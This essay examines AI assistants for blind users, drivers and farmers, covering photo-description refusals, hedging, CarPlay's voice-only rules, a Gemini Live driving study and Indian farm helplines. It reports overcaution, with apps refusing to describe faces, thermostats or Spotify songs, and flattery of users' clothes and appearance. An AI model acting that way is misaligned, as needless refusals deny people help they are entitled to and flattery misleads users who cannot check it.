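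Users learned little from the refusals. When OpenAI graded the style of refusals, it counted only short ones as correct, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." A blind user who hears this can't tell whether a rule or a bad photo caused the refusal. The blind people Adnin and Das interviewed tended to suspect their own photos first, so some may well retake a picture that the app will never describe.

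### Whom the refusal protects

The third party's interest varies widely from photo to photo. A stranger on a train has not agreed to let an AI company analyse their face. A relative who sends a family photo to a blind cousin presumably wants the cousin to know what is in it. When one AppleVis commenter asked for more detail about a photo of his wife in a bikini, the app replied that it wished to preserve her privacy, while she sat beside him laughing. That restriction was on adult content, not faces, but the mistake was similar.

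Blind people also have a stake in the privacy side of this dispute, because they appear in other people's photos and videos. *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (2022), a study of how people with visual impairments feel about cameras around them, includes a man whom others had, without his consent, filmed at conventions for blind people and posted online. Participants wanted to know when a camera was recording them, as sighted bystanders can. They also cared about the privacy of other bystanders, often more than their own.

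Medicine and navigation are different because the person who asks bears most of the risk. A blind woman can decide that an uncertain reading of her own pill bottle is better than a guess, but she can't accept a loss of privacy on behalf of a stranger. As models make fewer mistakes, there is less reason to refuse to read a label, but naming strangers becomes a greater threat to their privacy.

The danger of making a refusal too broad does carry over. Another AppleVis commenter was freezing in a hotel room and asked the app how to turn up the thermostat. It declined, citing a safety constraint. He called a volunteer, who found raised up and down buttons that he had missed by touch. If a rule about dangerous equipment was the cause, it left him cold without making him any safer. He at least had a good fallback that he could reach from the same app.

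### The case for equal access

Sighted people can see who is smiling in a photo or frowning across a table, and nobody asks them to get consent first. A rule against describing faces affects only the people who need the description, even though someone smiling in a photo has no more to fear from a blind viewer being told about the smile than from a sighted viewer seeing it.

In Truthdig's *How the Blind Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, a blind writer describes living "on the losing side of a one-way mirror", because sighted people can stare at blind people and judge them without their knowing. After the app resumed describing faces, it told him that a man in a photograph appeared "very pleased with himself", the kind of trivial information sighted people get all day. Some descriptions were more important. Redmond had seen users become emotional because the app had described their children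 to them for the first time.

An imperfect description may still be much better than none. In *An Answer-Shaped Object* (2026), Charli-Jo, a blind writer who has worked in assistive technology for four decades, gives the example of asking an AI what Paris looks like from the top of the Eiffel Tower. She can't see the view, so her comparison is "between the answer and nothing at all".

This argument is strong for descriptions and for recognising people the user knows, but weaker for naming strangers, because a sighted passenger can't learn the names of everyone on a bus by looking at them. Redmond compares the dispute to one in which a taxi driver objects to a guide dog and the blind passenger's right prevails. The comparison works for describing a smile, which affects the other person about as little as a dog in the back seat affects the driver, but naming a stranger can do that person far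 more harm.

Companies can also cite accessibility to introduce products meant for everyone. MacRumors (2026) reported on an internal Meta document about Name Tag, a feature that would let smart glasses identify people. Meta had planned to offer it first to attendees of a conference for the blind and then to the public, but the conference release never happened. The privacy group EPIC (2026) urged regulators to block the feature, calling it a "grave risk to privacy, safety, and civil liberties". In June, Meta removed unreleased code for the feature from the glasses' companion app, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026).

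A narrower tool could recognise only friends who had agreed and whose faces the user had saved. But *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) points out, in a discussion of automatic photo descriptions, that people may feel pushed into accepting face recognition because the alternative is a machine's description of their body or gender, and they may want neither.

Apps now describe faces, but not always with the details users want. Sharma, Ide and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 blind and low-vision Americans between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*. One complained that descriptions could be so cautious that they said only "two people", leaving out skin tone, gender and which friend was on the left. Her complaint suggests that lifting the block in 2023 didn't settle how much an app should say, though it doesn't show how often descriptions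 are this cautious or whether newer models still give them.

### When a false description is worse than none

In the American Foundation for the Blind's *Beyond Alt Text* (2025), Alex Katsarakes calls "better than nothing" a "dangerously low bar" and imagines an AI that describes people smiling at a party when the picture shows three people in suits at a funeral. A blind reader who gets no description knows that something is missing and can ask a friend, but the false description gives them no reason to ask, and they may post a cheerful comment under the photo.

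The description should therefore be compared with whatever the person would have done without it, since they would sometimes have done something else. But the people with the most to gain from an answer may also be the least able to judge it. Charli-Jo writes that if she asked an AI how to help a depressed husband, she might get subtly wrong advice and be unable to tell, because she is not a therapist.

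Confident mistakes are a serious problem, but they don't justify the 2023 refusal to describe faces. One tester told OpenAI that the app had "very confidently" reported a dish that was not on the menu, yet the app continued to read menus. If false descriptions justified blocking a whole subject, the company would have had to block most of what the app did. A better remedy is to have the app tell users which parts of the image are unclear.

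Some users already treat a description as a first pass. The blind author M. Leona Godin told Truthdig that Be My AI gets things wrong but tells her enough to decide whether to bring in a sighted person. That works for an archive photograph with an odd detail, but less well when a wrong description is plausible.

### Asking the app how you look

Protecting other people's privacy is no reason to refuse when blind users photograph themselves. Be My Eyes' *Announcing 'Be My AI'* (2023) listed checking make-up among the app's uses. Most of Sharma and colleagues' participants did not use AI to check their appearance, relying instead on touch, friends, family and paid human agents. One remembered an agent from Aira telling her that her bra was showing.

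A question about a bra strap or a stain has a right answer, but missing a stain is worse than wrongly reporting one. A false report makes the user change a clean shirt, but if the app misses a stain, she may wear the shirt to a job interview and never learn why people were looking at her. As with mould on cheese, the app should need better evidence to say that nothing is wrong than to report a problem.

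Questions about beauty have no factual answer, but an app can make an opinion sound like a measurement. *Pitfalls in Assistive Models for the Blind*, a newsletter article, summarises what the blind journalist Milagros Costabel wrote for the BBC about using Be My Eyes as a mirror. The app told her that with a less elongated jaw, her face might be closer to what is "objectively considered beautiful in your culture". Costabel couldn't look in a mirror and dismiss this, as a sighted woman could. Adding "probably" would not have helped, because there was no fact to be uncertain about.

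Costabel also interviewed a 20-year-old man who used AI to choose photos for a dating profile. The descriptions of his hair colour and expressions didn't match how he thought he looked, and he said this could make a person feel insecure. He couldn't check on his own whether he or the app was wrong.

Flattery is just as hard to detect. One early user was delighted that Be My AI made all her clothes "sound gorgeous". In *AI and the Blind*, a December 2023 podcast episode from the National Federation of the Blind, Aaron Cannon wondered whether the app would tell him if his outfit was hideous or "only say nice things". When the app calls something cute, he asks why, and sometimes gets a good reason. His host, Melissa Riccobono, would rather not hear such judgements at all.

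An app can satisfy both of them by describing first and giving an opinion only on request. If it says "Your shirt is green, your trousers are navy, and there's a dark mark below the left pocket", Riccobono can decide for herself. Cannon can then ask whether the colours go together, and the app can answer and say that this is a matter of taste.

### Letting users set their own level of caution

Blind users disagree about what they want to hear, so the obvious compromise is a setting that lets each person choose. Two AppleVis commenters proposed a switch for adult content after another complained that the companies were treating blind people like children. Buckley promised users a choice about "how, if, and when" to use the AI. The American Foundation for the Blind's survey report, *Aspirations for Future AI*, found that blind and low-vision respondents were more likely than others to treat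 customisation as a basic requirement.

A switch for adult content is easy to justify, at least for adults using it on their own photos, because they know what they are agreeing to hear. It is harder to make a good choice about a setting that makes the app answer when it is less sure, because the user may not know how many more errors it will cause.

Suppose a user asks an app 100 questions about photos. On a cautious setting, the app answers 70 and gets 3 wrong. On a bolder setting, it answers 95 and gets 12 wrong. In this invented example, the bolder setting gives her 25 more answers, but 9 of them, more than a third, are wrong. Because she will notice the extra answers at once and may never discover the extra errors, the bolder setting will seem better than it is.

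Users can also loosen the standard without changing a setting, by retaking a photo until they get the answer they want. One of Sharma and colleagues' participants photographed a pregnancy test, and the app reported several times that it was positive. After more photos it said negative, and the participant was relieved. Retaking a poor photo is sensible, but stopping at the first welcome answer is a bad way to decide between conflicting readings. The app could have pointed out the conflict and suggested taking a new test or asking a person to read this one.

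A setting offers a real choice only if the developer measures errors on photos that blind people take and uses those error rates to describe the options. "Answers more often, but about one answer in eight is wrong" is more useful than "bold". The developer should give separate error rates for different kinds of task, because Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' app was far better with colours than with printed text. Users should also be able to change the setting for a single question, so that a woman who accepts quick guesses about her socks can ask for a stricter check of her blouse before an interview.

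## Drivers who talk to AI assistants

Unlike a blind user, a driver could read an answer on the car's screen, but only by looking away from the road. Because of this danger, Apple banned chatbots in 2026 from showing their answers on that screen. But the ban also removes the most obvious way for drivers to check what they hear.

### Apple's rule against showing answers

CarPlay is Apple's system for using iPhone apps on a car's built-in screen. AppleInsider reports that Apple updated its CarPlay developer guide on February 9, 2026, to allow "voice-based conversational apps", starting with version 26.4 of the iPhone's software. Until then, companies such as OpenAI could not offer their chatbots in CarPlay, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Brings CarPlay Support for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini*.

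iDrop News' *iOS 26.4 Opens CarPlay to ChatGPT and Gemini* quotes the conditions. A chatbot must rely mainly on voice from the moment it opens, and it may hold the car's audio only while someone is using its voice features. It must also suit the driving environment, for which the guide gives the example "don't show text or imagery in response to queries". Developers on Apple's forum now cite an edition dated October 13, so the wording may have changed since February.

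In Apple's developer talk *Rev up your CarPlay app* (2026), an engineer explains that a chatbot can use the car's screen to show a short prompt, an icon for the state of the conversation and up to two action buttons, for example to start navigation or place a call. In Apple's *Clarification and disambiguation in voice-only mode*, a developer asks whether an app must rely on speech alone when a request is unclear, and another engineer replies that it can use alerts or preset screens. So a driver who asks about a medicine might see a button for calling the pharmacy, but not the advice itself or its source.

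This is a good rule while the car is moving. A car at 100 km/h travels 56 metres in two seconds, and comparing an answer with its source takes much longer. A driver who reads to check an answer could easily cause more harm than a wrong answer would.

The rule makes less sense for passengers, who could read the screen aloud, and for drivers who have parked. The quoted wording doesn't mention parked cars, but Apple now lets some cars play video on the same screen when they aren't moving. Apple could also let chatbots show the text and sources of recent answers when the car isn't moving.

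### What the chatbots can do in a car

ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude, Grok and Gemini are available in CarPlay. According to OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT in CarPlay*, drivers can start a voice chat or continue a recent one, but ChatGPT has no access to maps, vehicle information or the car's live location. Microsoft suggests using Copilot to get quick answers, prepare for meetings and catch up on email.

Google's standalone Gemini app came to Apple CarPlay on November 11, 2026, though CarPlay users could already talk to Gemini inside Google Maps. *Google brings the standalone Gemini app and Gemini Live to Apple CarPlay* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the app can summarise a driver's email and calendar and hold an open-ended conversation, but can't change the music or control other CarPlay apps. On Android Auto, Google's counterpart to CarPlay, Gemini is replacing the older Google Assistant, so drivers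 also use it to find places, make calls and send messages.

These differences determine which questions an assistant should answer. If a driver asks ChatGPT whether to take the next exit, it has no information about which exit is next, but it might still give a plausible answer based on its training data about the area. It should decline and explain why, for example by saying "I can't see where you are. Follow the signs or ask your map app." Gemini in Google Maps has the driver's route, so it should answer the same question.

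### The Gemini Live road study

The most direct evidence of how much attention these conversations take comes from *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini Live on public roads in Bowie, Maryland. Three of the five authors work at Exponent, a consulting firm, and the other two work at Google. Google paid for the study, helped conceive it and contributed to the decision to submit it for publication.

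The researchers recruited 32 drivers and excluded six, for reasons that included equipment failure. The abstract lists 32 participants, but the paper describes a balanced sample of 24, with equal numbers of men and women in four age groups. The oldest group was aged 55 to 60, so the results don't cover the older adults who may find it hardest to listen and drive at once.

Each participant did five tasks while driving. They followed a route on the car's screen, made hands-free phone calls, asked Gemini single questions, and had longer conversations with it. The fifth task was a demanding memory test in which they judged sums true or false while remembering a list of words.

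The researchers measured mental load with a small device attached to each driver's collarbone. It buzzed every three to five seconds, and the driver had to press a switch on one finger within two and a half seconds. Drivers miss more buzzes when their minds are more occupied. Special glasses recorded when drivers looked at the car's screen.

| Task | Approximate length | Buzzes missed | Average glance at screen | Total time looking at screen |
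|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the on-screen route | 5 minutes | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 16.5 s |
| Hands-free call | 1.5 minutes | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 13.2 s |
| Single question to Gemini | 35 seconds | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 5.6 s |
| Longer talk with Gemini | 2 minutes | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 10.1 s |
| Memory test | 5 to 6 minutes | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 13.3 s |

Talking to Gemini took about as much attention as a phone call, and clearly more than following the route. Monk and colleagues also say the memory test was harder than either kind of Gemini conversation, but for single questions the difference in missed buzzes was not statistically significant. They acknowledge that the buzzer test is poor at separating moderate loads, so Gemini could be somewhat more or less demanding than a call without the test detecting it.

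The short glances are reassuring, but total glance time should be judged against the length of each task. Participants looked at the screen for about 16% of the time during a single question, compared with about 5% when only following the route. Starting Gemini Live took two taps, which may explain part of the difference, but a voice-first assistant still doesn't keep a driver's eyes on the road all the time.

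The test conditions were also fairly easy. The route avoided highways and heavy traffic, and the speed limit never exceeded 45 mph (72 km/h). The researchers excluded trials disrupted by a missed turn, a lost connection or unusually difficult traffic, and used practice trials in their place. Replacing these trials makes the tasks easier to compare but removes some of the moments when a conversation might be most dangerous. On the other hand, participants couldn't choose when to talk, whereas ordinary drivers can wait for a red light.

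Researchers still disagree about how dangerous it is to talk on the phone while driving. Monk and colleagues cite experiments in which conversation slowed drivers' reactions, but also studies of everyday driving that found no increase in crashes during hands-free calls. Drivers may compensate by slowing down, leaving more space or pausing the conversation. A chatbot that keeps talking through a difficult junction would make pausing harder.

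The study did not test whether Gemini's answers were right. Participants gave Gemini a median score of 5 out of 5 for usefulness and for doing what they asked. But errors they didn't notice would not have lowered these scores, as with VisionPal's trust ratings. Drivers who miss more than four in ten buzzes probably have little attention left to judge what they hear.

The US has no official distraction standard for voice interfaces. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, planned to cover them in the last of three phases of distraction guidelines, but it has not published that part. Monk and colleagues therefore used its limits for built-in screens, which are two seconds for a single glance and 12 seconds in total for a task. Average times for both kinds of Gemini conversation were below these limits. But NHTSA also requires at least 85% of participants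 to stay under the 12-second total, and the longer conversations did not meet that requirement. They did meet the car industry's own limit of 20 seconds.

Limits on glances can't show whether a spoken reply is too long to follow, or what an assistant should do when it isn't sure. For now, American drivers depend on companies such as Apple and Google to decide both.

### The bridge in Hickory

Navigation apps without a chatbot can also give drivers dangerous directions. On the night of September 30, 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home from his daughter's birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina. According to his family, he was following Google Maps through an unfamiliar neighbourhood when it directed him over a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. His Jeep fell about six metres into a creek, and he drowned. State troopers found no barriers or warning signs at the bridge.

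In September 2023 his family sued Google and companies they considered responsible for the road. They alleged that a local resident had reported the collapse through Google Maps in 2020, and that Google had replied that it was reviewing the suggestion. Google expressed its sympathy and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. News reports from that month cover only the filing, so they don't establish that Google was legally at fault.

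The case involved no language model. The alleged error was an out-of-date map rather than an invented fact, so the case doesn't show how often conversational AI gives wrong directions. A chatbot connected to the same map could still repeat the mistake, and one without a map would have no information about the bridge.

The Hickory case is more useful for showing how drivers catch errors. They can't look up a route while driving, but they are watching the road, and a barrier or a "bridge closed" sign will usually alert them to a bad instruction. This makes drivers safer than a blind pedestrian who hears that a road is clear. Paxson had little chance of noticing the error in time because it was dark and there was nothing to warn him.

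A specific warning, such as "Someone has reported that the bridge ahead is gone", would have given him a reason to stop, while a disclaimer that "routes may be inaccurate" would hardly have helped. Better still, the software could have routed him around the bridge until somebody had checked the report. If the report was false, the detour would only have delayed drivers by a few minutes. A map company can't close every road that one user complains about, but it should need much less evidence to route people around a bridge than to send them across it in the dark.

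A conversational assistant could make this sort of error easier to catch, because an uneasy driver could ask, "Is this bridge open?" Asking would help only if the assistant checked recent reports and told the driver about them. If it consulted the same old map and said "yes", the route would seem better checked than it was.

### What a hedge costs at the wheel

Drivers have complained that Gemini, Google's assistant, talks too much. Hawkins (2026) writes in *Android Auto's Gemini Switch Leaves Drivers Frustrated* that it tends to "rattle on" about a request before or after completing it. Some drivers asked it to find nearby places, picked one from the screen, and then had to listen while it kept describing the options. In Sweden, Karlsson (2026) reported similar complaints in *Bilförarna blir galna*.

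In a reader poll in Horne (2026), *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto*, 29% of the 598 votes went to "Too chatty and unreliable" and 5% to "I love it". The voters chose to take part, so they may not represent drivers in general. The first option also combines two complaints, and a designer needs to know which one people meant because shortening Gemini's replies would not make them more reliable.

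Drivers have also found Gemini unreliable. *Android Auto Users Aren't Happy With Gemini* (Wanjala, 2026) describes reports of wrong answers and of commands that worked one day but not the next. Gemini texted one driver's arrival time to his wife, but the following day it told him this was impossible. *Gemini for Android Auto is just giving up on answers for some* (Schoon, 2026) reported in October that Gemini was failing to answer some drivers at all. When another driver, cited by Hawkins, asked for songs on Spotify, Gemini misapplied a sensible restriction and replied that it couldn't help with playing videos while driving.

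None of these complaints were about expressions of uncertainty, but they show how little patience drivers have for extra words. At an ordinary speaking pace, "I'm fairly sure, but I can't see live road closures" takes about four seconds to say. A car at 100 km/h travels about 110 metres in that time. The 15-word disclaimer in the 2021 medication experiment would take about six seconds, or 170 metres.

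It isn't clear how much this extra listening harms driving. Monk and colleagues found that drivers didn't miss more buzzes as a conversation went on, at least up to 14 turns or six minutes. This suggests a long conversation doesn't become steadily more tiring, but it keeps the driver at the higher load for longer. The researchers didn't compare short replies with long ones, or hedged replies with plain ones.

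They do cite evidence that speaking interferes with driving more than listening does. If so, a question the driver has to answer may distract the driver more than a hedge of the same length. Hawkins complains that Gemini often asks him to clarify a destination, even one he visits regularly. It could instead say, "Going to the Main Street branch," a form of read-back that requires him to speak only if the destination is wrong. The extra question is often worth asking before a call or a message, because a mistake there may be hard to undo.

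A hedge is worth a driver's attention if it could change what they do. A driver heading for a mountain pass needs to hear "I don't know whether it's open tonight", because they can stop and find out before the climb. The assistant doesn't need to say how certain it is about an actor's age. For directions, the most useful hedge is often "Follow the signs if they differ from my directions", because the driver can act on it without looking away from the road.

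### A short answer now, the rest after parking

An assistant can often avoid a long spoken reply by splitting the answer in two. While the car is moving, it gives only what the driver can safely act on. Once the car is parked, it adds the explanation, the sources and any remaining uncertainty.

Suppose a driver with a cold buys night-time cold tablets at a petrol station and, back on the road, asks the assistant whether to take one. The assistant could reply, "Not while you're driving. Night-time cold tablets can make you drowsy. I'll save the details for when you've parked." The saved message would explain which ingredients cause drowsiness, how long the effect may last and which other medicines to avoid. It should begin with the same warning, because the driver may read it at a rest stop with two hours of driving left.

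Deferral is already partly possible. Gemini syncs conversations between CarPlay and the phone, so, as Oberoi notes, a driver can return to one after arriving. But a saved transcript contains only what the assistant already told the driver. For deferral to work, the assistant must also decide what to leave out of the spoken reply, add sources to the written one, and remind the driver to read it.

The reminder must arrive after the car is parked, because a notification that arrives while the car is moving would tempt the driver to pick up the phone, which is more dangerous than reading the car's screen. But OpenAI says that ChatGPT in CarPlay can't access vehicle information, so the app can't use the car's own data to detect when it has parked. The app could wait for the phone to disconnect from the car, but one developer complained on Apple's forum in 2026 that he could find no reliable way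 for an app to detect this in the background. Apple could solve the problem by delivering such messages itself once the trip ends.

Many drivers will never open the saved message. Chatbot users often ignore the sources even with a screen in front of them, and a driver who has just arrived has other things to do. The spoken part must therefore be safe for someone who hears nothing else. "Yes, you can take that, and I'll send you the exceptions" is unsafe because the driver might swallow the tablet before reading that they are an exception.

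The assistant also shouldn't defer every question. If it sends a message after each remark about football or the weather, drivers will learn to dismiss all its messages, including the one about the tablets.

### When the answer can't wait

An explanation saved for later doesn't help a driver who asks, "Is this my exit?" At 100 km/h, a driver 300 metres from an exit will reach it in about 11 seconds. A reply that begins with a caveat could take up half that time, and the driver also needs time to change lanes.

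If the assistant has the route and is confident, it should begin with the action, as in "Yes, take this exit." If it isn't confident, the safest short answer is usually "Stay on this road. I'll find another way." A missed exit normally adds a few minutes, while a late swerve across a lane can cause a crash. Staying on the road would be wrong if it were closed or flooded ahead, but then the driver should slow down and follow the signs, whatever the assistant says.

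Drivers can wait a few minutes to check some answers, but not until the journey ends. A driver heading for a ferry may ask whether the last one leaves at six or seven. If the assistant doesn't give its sources until the driver parks at the harbour, the ferry may already have left. The assistant should give the earlier time, "Plan for six", and offer to phone the ferry company. Apple's action buttons let an app offer such a call, although a voice command would be better in a moving car.

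In a medical emergency, waiting until the car is parked to answer can be fatal. A man alone on a motorway might feel pressure in his chest and ask whether it could be heartburn. It could be, but he can't safely find out while driving, and if it's his heart, he may lose consciousness at the wheel. As with a home speaker, getting help comes before discussing causes, but here the assistant must also get him off the road. It should say, "This could be your heart. Pull over as soon as it's safe and call emergency services."

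It should also help him make the call. ChatGPT can't control other apps in CarPlay, according to OpenAI, so it may have to tell him to ask Siri to dial. Developers should test this handover in a real car, because a man with chest pain shouldn't have to work out which assistant can make calls. If the cause turns out to be heartburn, he will have stopped unnecessarily, and stopping beside a motorway has its own risks, but they are smaller than the risk of passing out at 100 km/h.

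## Farmers who phone an AI for advice

Many farmers who phone an AI for advice can't read the answer afterwards, as a driver can after parking, because they read little or called from a basic phone and received only a voice. In India, anyone with a basic phone can now dial 155261 and ask an AI assistant called Bharati about crops, pests, weather and prices.

### India's 155261 helpline

Bharati is the voice of Bharat-VISTAAR, a farm advice platform that the Indian government launched in Jaipur on February 17, 2026. According to ChiniMandi's *‘Bharat-VISTAAR’ launched*, the crop advice comes from the Indian Council of Agricultural Research, the weather forecasts from the India Meteorological Department, and the market prices from a service called Agmarknet. Farmers can also ask about government schemes, including crop insurance and farm credit.

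The phone line started in Hindi and English, while linked systems served Marathi and Gujarati speakers. The government planned to add four languages within three months and five more within six, according to Tech Observer's *Centre Launches AI-Powered Bharat-VISTAAR Platform for Farmers*. But in late June, *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), a page from the government think tank NITI Aayog, still listed only Hindi and English. On November 12, the state of Telangana signed an agreement to bring the assistant to its farmers in Telugu, according to the news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026).

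By July the platform had served more than 300,000 farmers and handled over 7.2 million queries, according to Press Information Bureau's *The New Era of Indian Agriculture and Allied Sectors* (2026). Those farmers are about 0.2% of the 140 million in NITI Aayog's headline. They averaged about 24 queries each, so the platform may count each turn of a conversation as a query. IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026) reports that the totals combine the website, app, chatbot and phone line, so they don't show how many farmers got their advice only by voice.

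ChiniMandi's list of launch services includes registering a complaint about an income support scheme, but it doesn't include transferring a caller from Bharati to a human adviser. The government plans to connect the platform to local advisers later. For now, farmers can call separate services staffed by people, if they know about them.

Nobody seems to have published an independent check of Bharati's accuracy. In July a minister told parliament that the government had made no specific assessment of AI's overall impact on farming. The government runs periodic security audits of the platform, but these don't cover the accuracy of advice such as pesticide doses.

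At the launch of Bharat VISTAAR, an agriculture AI tool in India, Agriculture Minister Shivraj Singh Chouhan said callers would get immediate responses about "necessary pesticides", according to The CSR Journal. Free Press Journal's *Bharat VISTAAR Agriculture AI Tool Launched In India* reported that he also promised "Ask and get straight answers". But sometimes the right response is to ask the caller another question or say "I don't know".

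### What Farm Vaidya had to fix

Farm Vaidya, an Indian start-up whose voice agent advises Telugu-speaking farmers by phone, has been more open about its errors. *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, by Babu and Ramadugo, describes how the agent was developed. They wrote it for the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), which advised the project. The account is not independent, because one of them is the start-up's chief executive.

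The agent sometimes gave incomplete answers or wrong doses, or skipped a question it needed to ask. Open-source speech recognition had error rates of 50% or more because of dialects, slang and farm noise. Farmers also used names for crops and pests that appeared in no textbook or dataset.

The company limited the agent's sources to university and government advice. Its staff went from village to village recording conversations, and collected more than 5,000 local terms. The company gathered recordings of farm speech in ten Indian languages to train its own speech recogniser. It also rewrote the agent's prompts so that the agent would ask questions before advising. Farmers found even correct answers unnatural, so the company then trained the agent on real conversations between scientists and farmers.

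These repairs address the right problems. Babu and Ramadugo report more than 5,000 minutes (about 83 hours) of live calls and write that the trial tested accuracy, but they give no accuracy figure for the repaired system. A more natural voice will also make the system sound more like a local expert, even when its answers are wrong. Babu and Ramadugo call for mandatory transparency and independent audits of farming AI.

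The company aims for a word error rate below 3% in its speech recogniser. This rate counts the words the recogniser changes, drops or adds, as a share of the words the person said. Even at 3%, if errors fell at random, only about 54% of 20-word questions would be transcribed without a mistake. Most of the mistakes would be harmless, such as a missing "please". But local crop and pest names are rare words, so they are harder to recognise, and the correct dose may depend on them.

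### How a misheard word becomes a wrong dose

In Hindi, a tomato is *tamatar* and a pea is *matar*. In the hypothetical call below, a farmer standing beside a running pump asks how much fungicide to mix for mildew on his tomatoes. The doses are invented, but the steps follow the usual design of these systems.

1. The pump drowns out the first syllable, and the recogniser writes "matar".
2. The software searches its library of official advice for mildew on peas and finds a page on exactly that.
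3. The language model takes the dose from the page, which is 3 grams per litre of water. The page on tomatoes gives 2 grams.
4. A synthetic voice says, "Mix 3 grams in each litre of water and spray in the evening."

The farmer hears a fluent answer that gives a plausible number but doesn't mention peas, so he mixes one and a half times the correct dose. The packet might give the right dose, but he may not be able to read it.

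Every step after the first worked as designed. Limiting the system to official sources didn't help, because the dose came from official advice for another crop. Requiring more confidence before answering might not help either, because a question about peas closely matches a page about peas.

The simplest protection is to name the crop in the answer. If the voice says "For your peas, mix 3 grams", a tomato grower will probably object. This read-back adds only three words, but it doesn't catch every error. In the 2021 medication experiment, people still followed harmful advice after a third of the garbled read-backs.

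Pest names are harder to confirm. If the speech recogniser turns a village name for one insect into the textbook name of another, the farmer may never have heard the textbook name and could easily take it for the official name of his own pest. A description works better, such as "Small white insects that fly up when you shake the plant. Is that right?"

Farm Vaidya's list of local terms could also help here, because the agent can repeat the word the farmer used. The list should record where each term came from, since the same name can mean different insects in different places.

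### Questions before advice

*Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes Krishi Sathi, a chatbot built around clarifying questions. It takes typed or spoken questions in Hindi and English. It specialises in onions and grapes, and sorts questions about them into 47 topics. Each topic has a list of two to five required facts, and the chatbot asks for any that are missing, usually over two or three turns.

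In the published example, a farmer asks why his onion leaves are turning yellow. The chatbot asks where he is growing them, then asks about the season and variety. These questions are useful, but they wouldn't reveal whether the chatbot had misheard the crop. It also doesn't ask which leaves are yellow or what he has already sprayed.

The published list for pest management in onions similarly omits what the pest looks like, though it covers the state, season, variety, and times of sowing and transplanting. A conversation that follows a fixed list can seem thorough but miss the fact needed to choose a treatment.

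Vijayvargia and colleagues report that Krishi Sathi's follow-up questions were relevant, or rightly absent, in 82.85% of cases. They didn't compare it with a version that asked nothing, so the study doesn't show how many wrong answers the questions prevented. Each question also lengthens the phone call, and the recogniser can mishear the reply. The agent should ask a question only if the reply could change the advice, and should name the crop when it asks. For example, it can check both the crop and the symptom by asking, "Are the spots on your tomatoes dry or wet?"

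### What "97.53% accuracy" measured

The Krishi Sathi paper reports a "Query Response Accuracy" of 97.53%, its most impressive figure, but doesn't define the measure, identify who judged the answers or give the number of test questions. The percentage would fit 79 correct answers out of 81, in which case the true error rate could be as high as about 9%, at the upper 95% confidence limit. The chatbot also completed exactly 97.53% of queries, so the two measures may overlap.

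The 97.53% accuracy figure doesn't cover speech recognition, for which the paper gives only "partial data" and calls the early results promising. If the recogniser caught the crop and the problem in nine calls out of ten, and the rest of the system was right 97.53% of the time, only about 88% of callers would get a correct answer to their own question. The specialised advice also covers just two crops, and a single accuracy score counts a wrong planting date the same as a wrong pesticide dose.

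Vijayvargia and colleagues write that Krishi Sathi sends low-confidence questions to the basic version of the language model, which hasn't had the extra farm training. This is odd, because a human helpline would pass a hard question to a specialist. The evaluation includes a measure called "escalation accuracy", which presumably concerns handover to a person, but the only result reported is that most cases didn't trigger it.

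### KrishokBondhu's long answers

*KrishokBondhu* (Ameen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone service for Bengali-speaking farmers in Bangladesh. The service searches about 2,500 pages of farm handbooks and manuals, and a small language model, Gemma 3-4B, writes the answer. Agricultural experts rated 72.7% of its answers as high quality, 9.1% as moderate and 18.2% as poor.

The paper doesn't give the number of questions, but these percentages would fit eight, one and two answers out of eleven. It reports no test of speech recognition and no trial with farmers, so the result is weak evidence of how often a caller would get good advice. It is still more modest and more informative than Krishi Sathi's single score.

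Most of the poor answers were about topics that the documents barely covered or that were too recent to appear in them. The system should abstain on such questions. The model had instructions to acknowledge uncertainty, but Ameen and colleagues don't report how often it did.

KrishokBondhu scored 4.53 out of 5 in a comparison with KisanQRS, an earlier system trained on records from India's farm call centres, which scored 3.13. The comparison apparently used only three matched questions. KrishokBondhu's advantage came mostly from completeness and background information. Its answers averaged 692 characters, compared with 87 for KisanQRS.

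A 692-character answer takes most of a minute to speak, and a farmer would have to remember the dose while listening to the advice on prevention that follows. Anyone testing a phone service should have people listen to an answer once and then say what they would do.

One sample answer about fungus on wheat lists three fungicides and refers the farmer to the packet for the correct dose. The service is also meant for people with limited literacy, and for them this answer leaves out the most important number, though the advice is reasonable for someone who can read. ChatGPT made the same mistake when it told a blind woman to check a label.

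All three matched answers also referred the farmer to an expert, which is only a disclaimer if every answer ends that way.

### The case for answering

Human experts are scarce. Kisan Sarathi, an Indian service that routes farmers' questions to specialists, has 4,767 ICAR scientists for 29.5 million registered farmers, according to IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026). That is about 6,200 farmers per scientist. The service handled 1.92 million queries in its first five years, while Bharat-VISTAAR handled 7.2 million in about five months. The two may count queries differently.

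India also has 731 local farm science centres, where a farmer can ask for advice in person. There is only about one per district, so the trip may take a day, and that delay could harm the crop.

Human advice isn't always good either, so an AI helpline doesn't have to be perfect to improve on it. Vijayvargia and colleagues cite a 2017 study of the Kisan Call Centres, a government helpline staffed by people, in which only 57% of farmers said the advice had solved their problem. The centres answered 93.9% of calls effectively in Punjab but 45.7% in Gujarat, perhaps because too few experts spoke the local language.

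A farmer who gets no answer may ask a neighbour or the shopkeeper who sells pesticides. The shopkeeper can look at a diseased leaf, which Bharati can't do over the phone, but also earns money from every bottle they sell. The neighbour has nothing to sell, but may pass on a dose that worked on a different crop. If those are the realistic alternatives, refusing all questions about pesticides would probably do more harm than good.

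### Doses and debts are hard to undo

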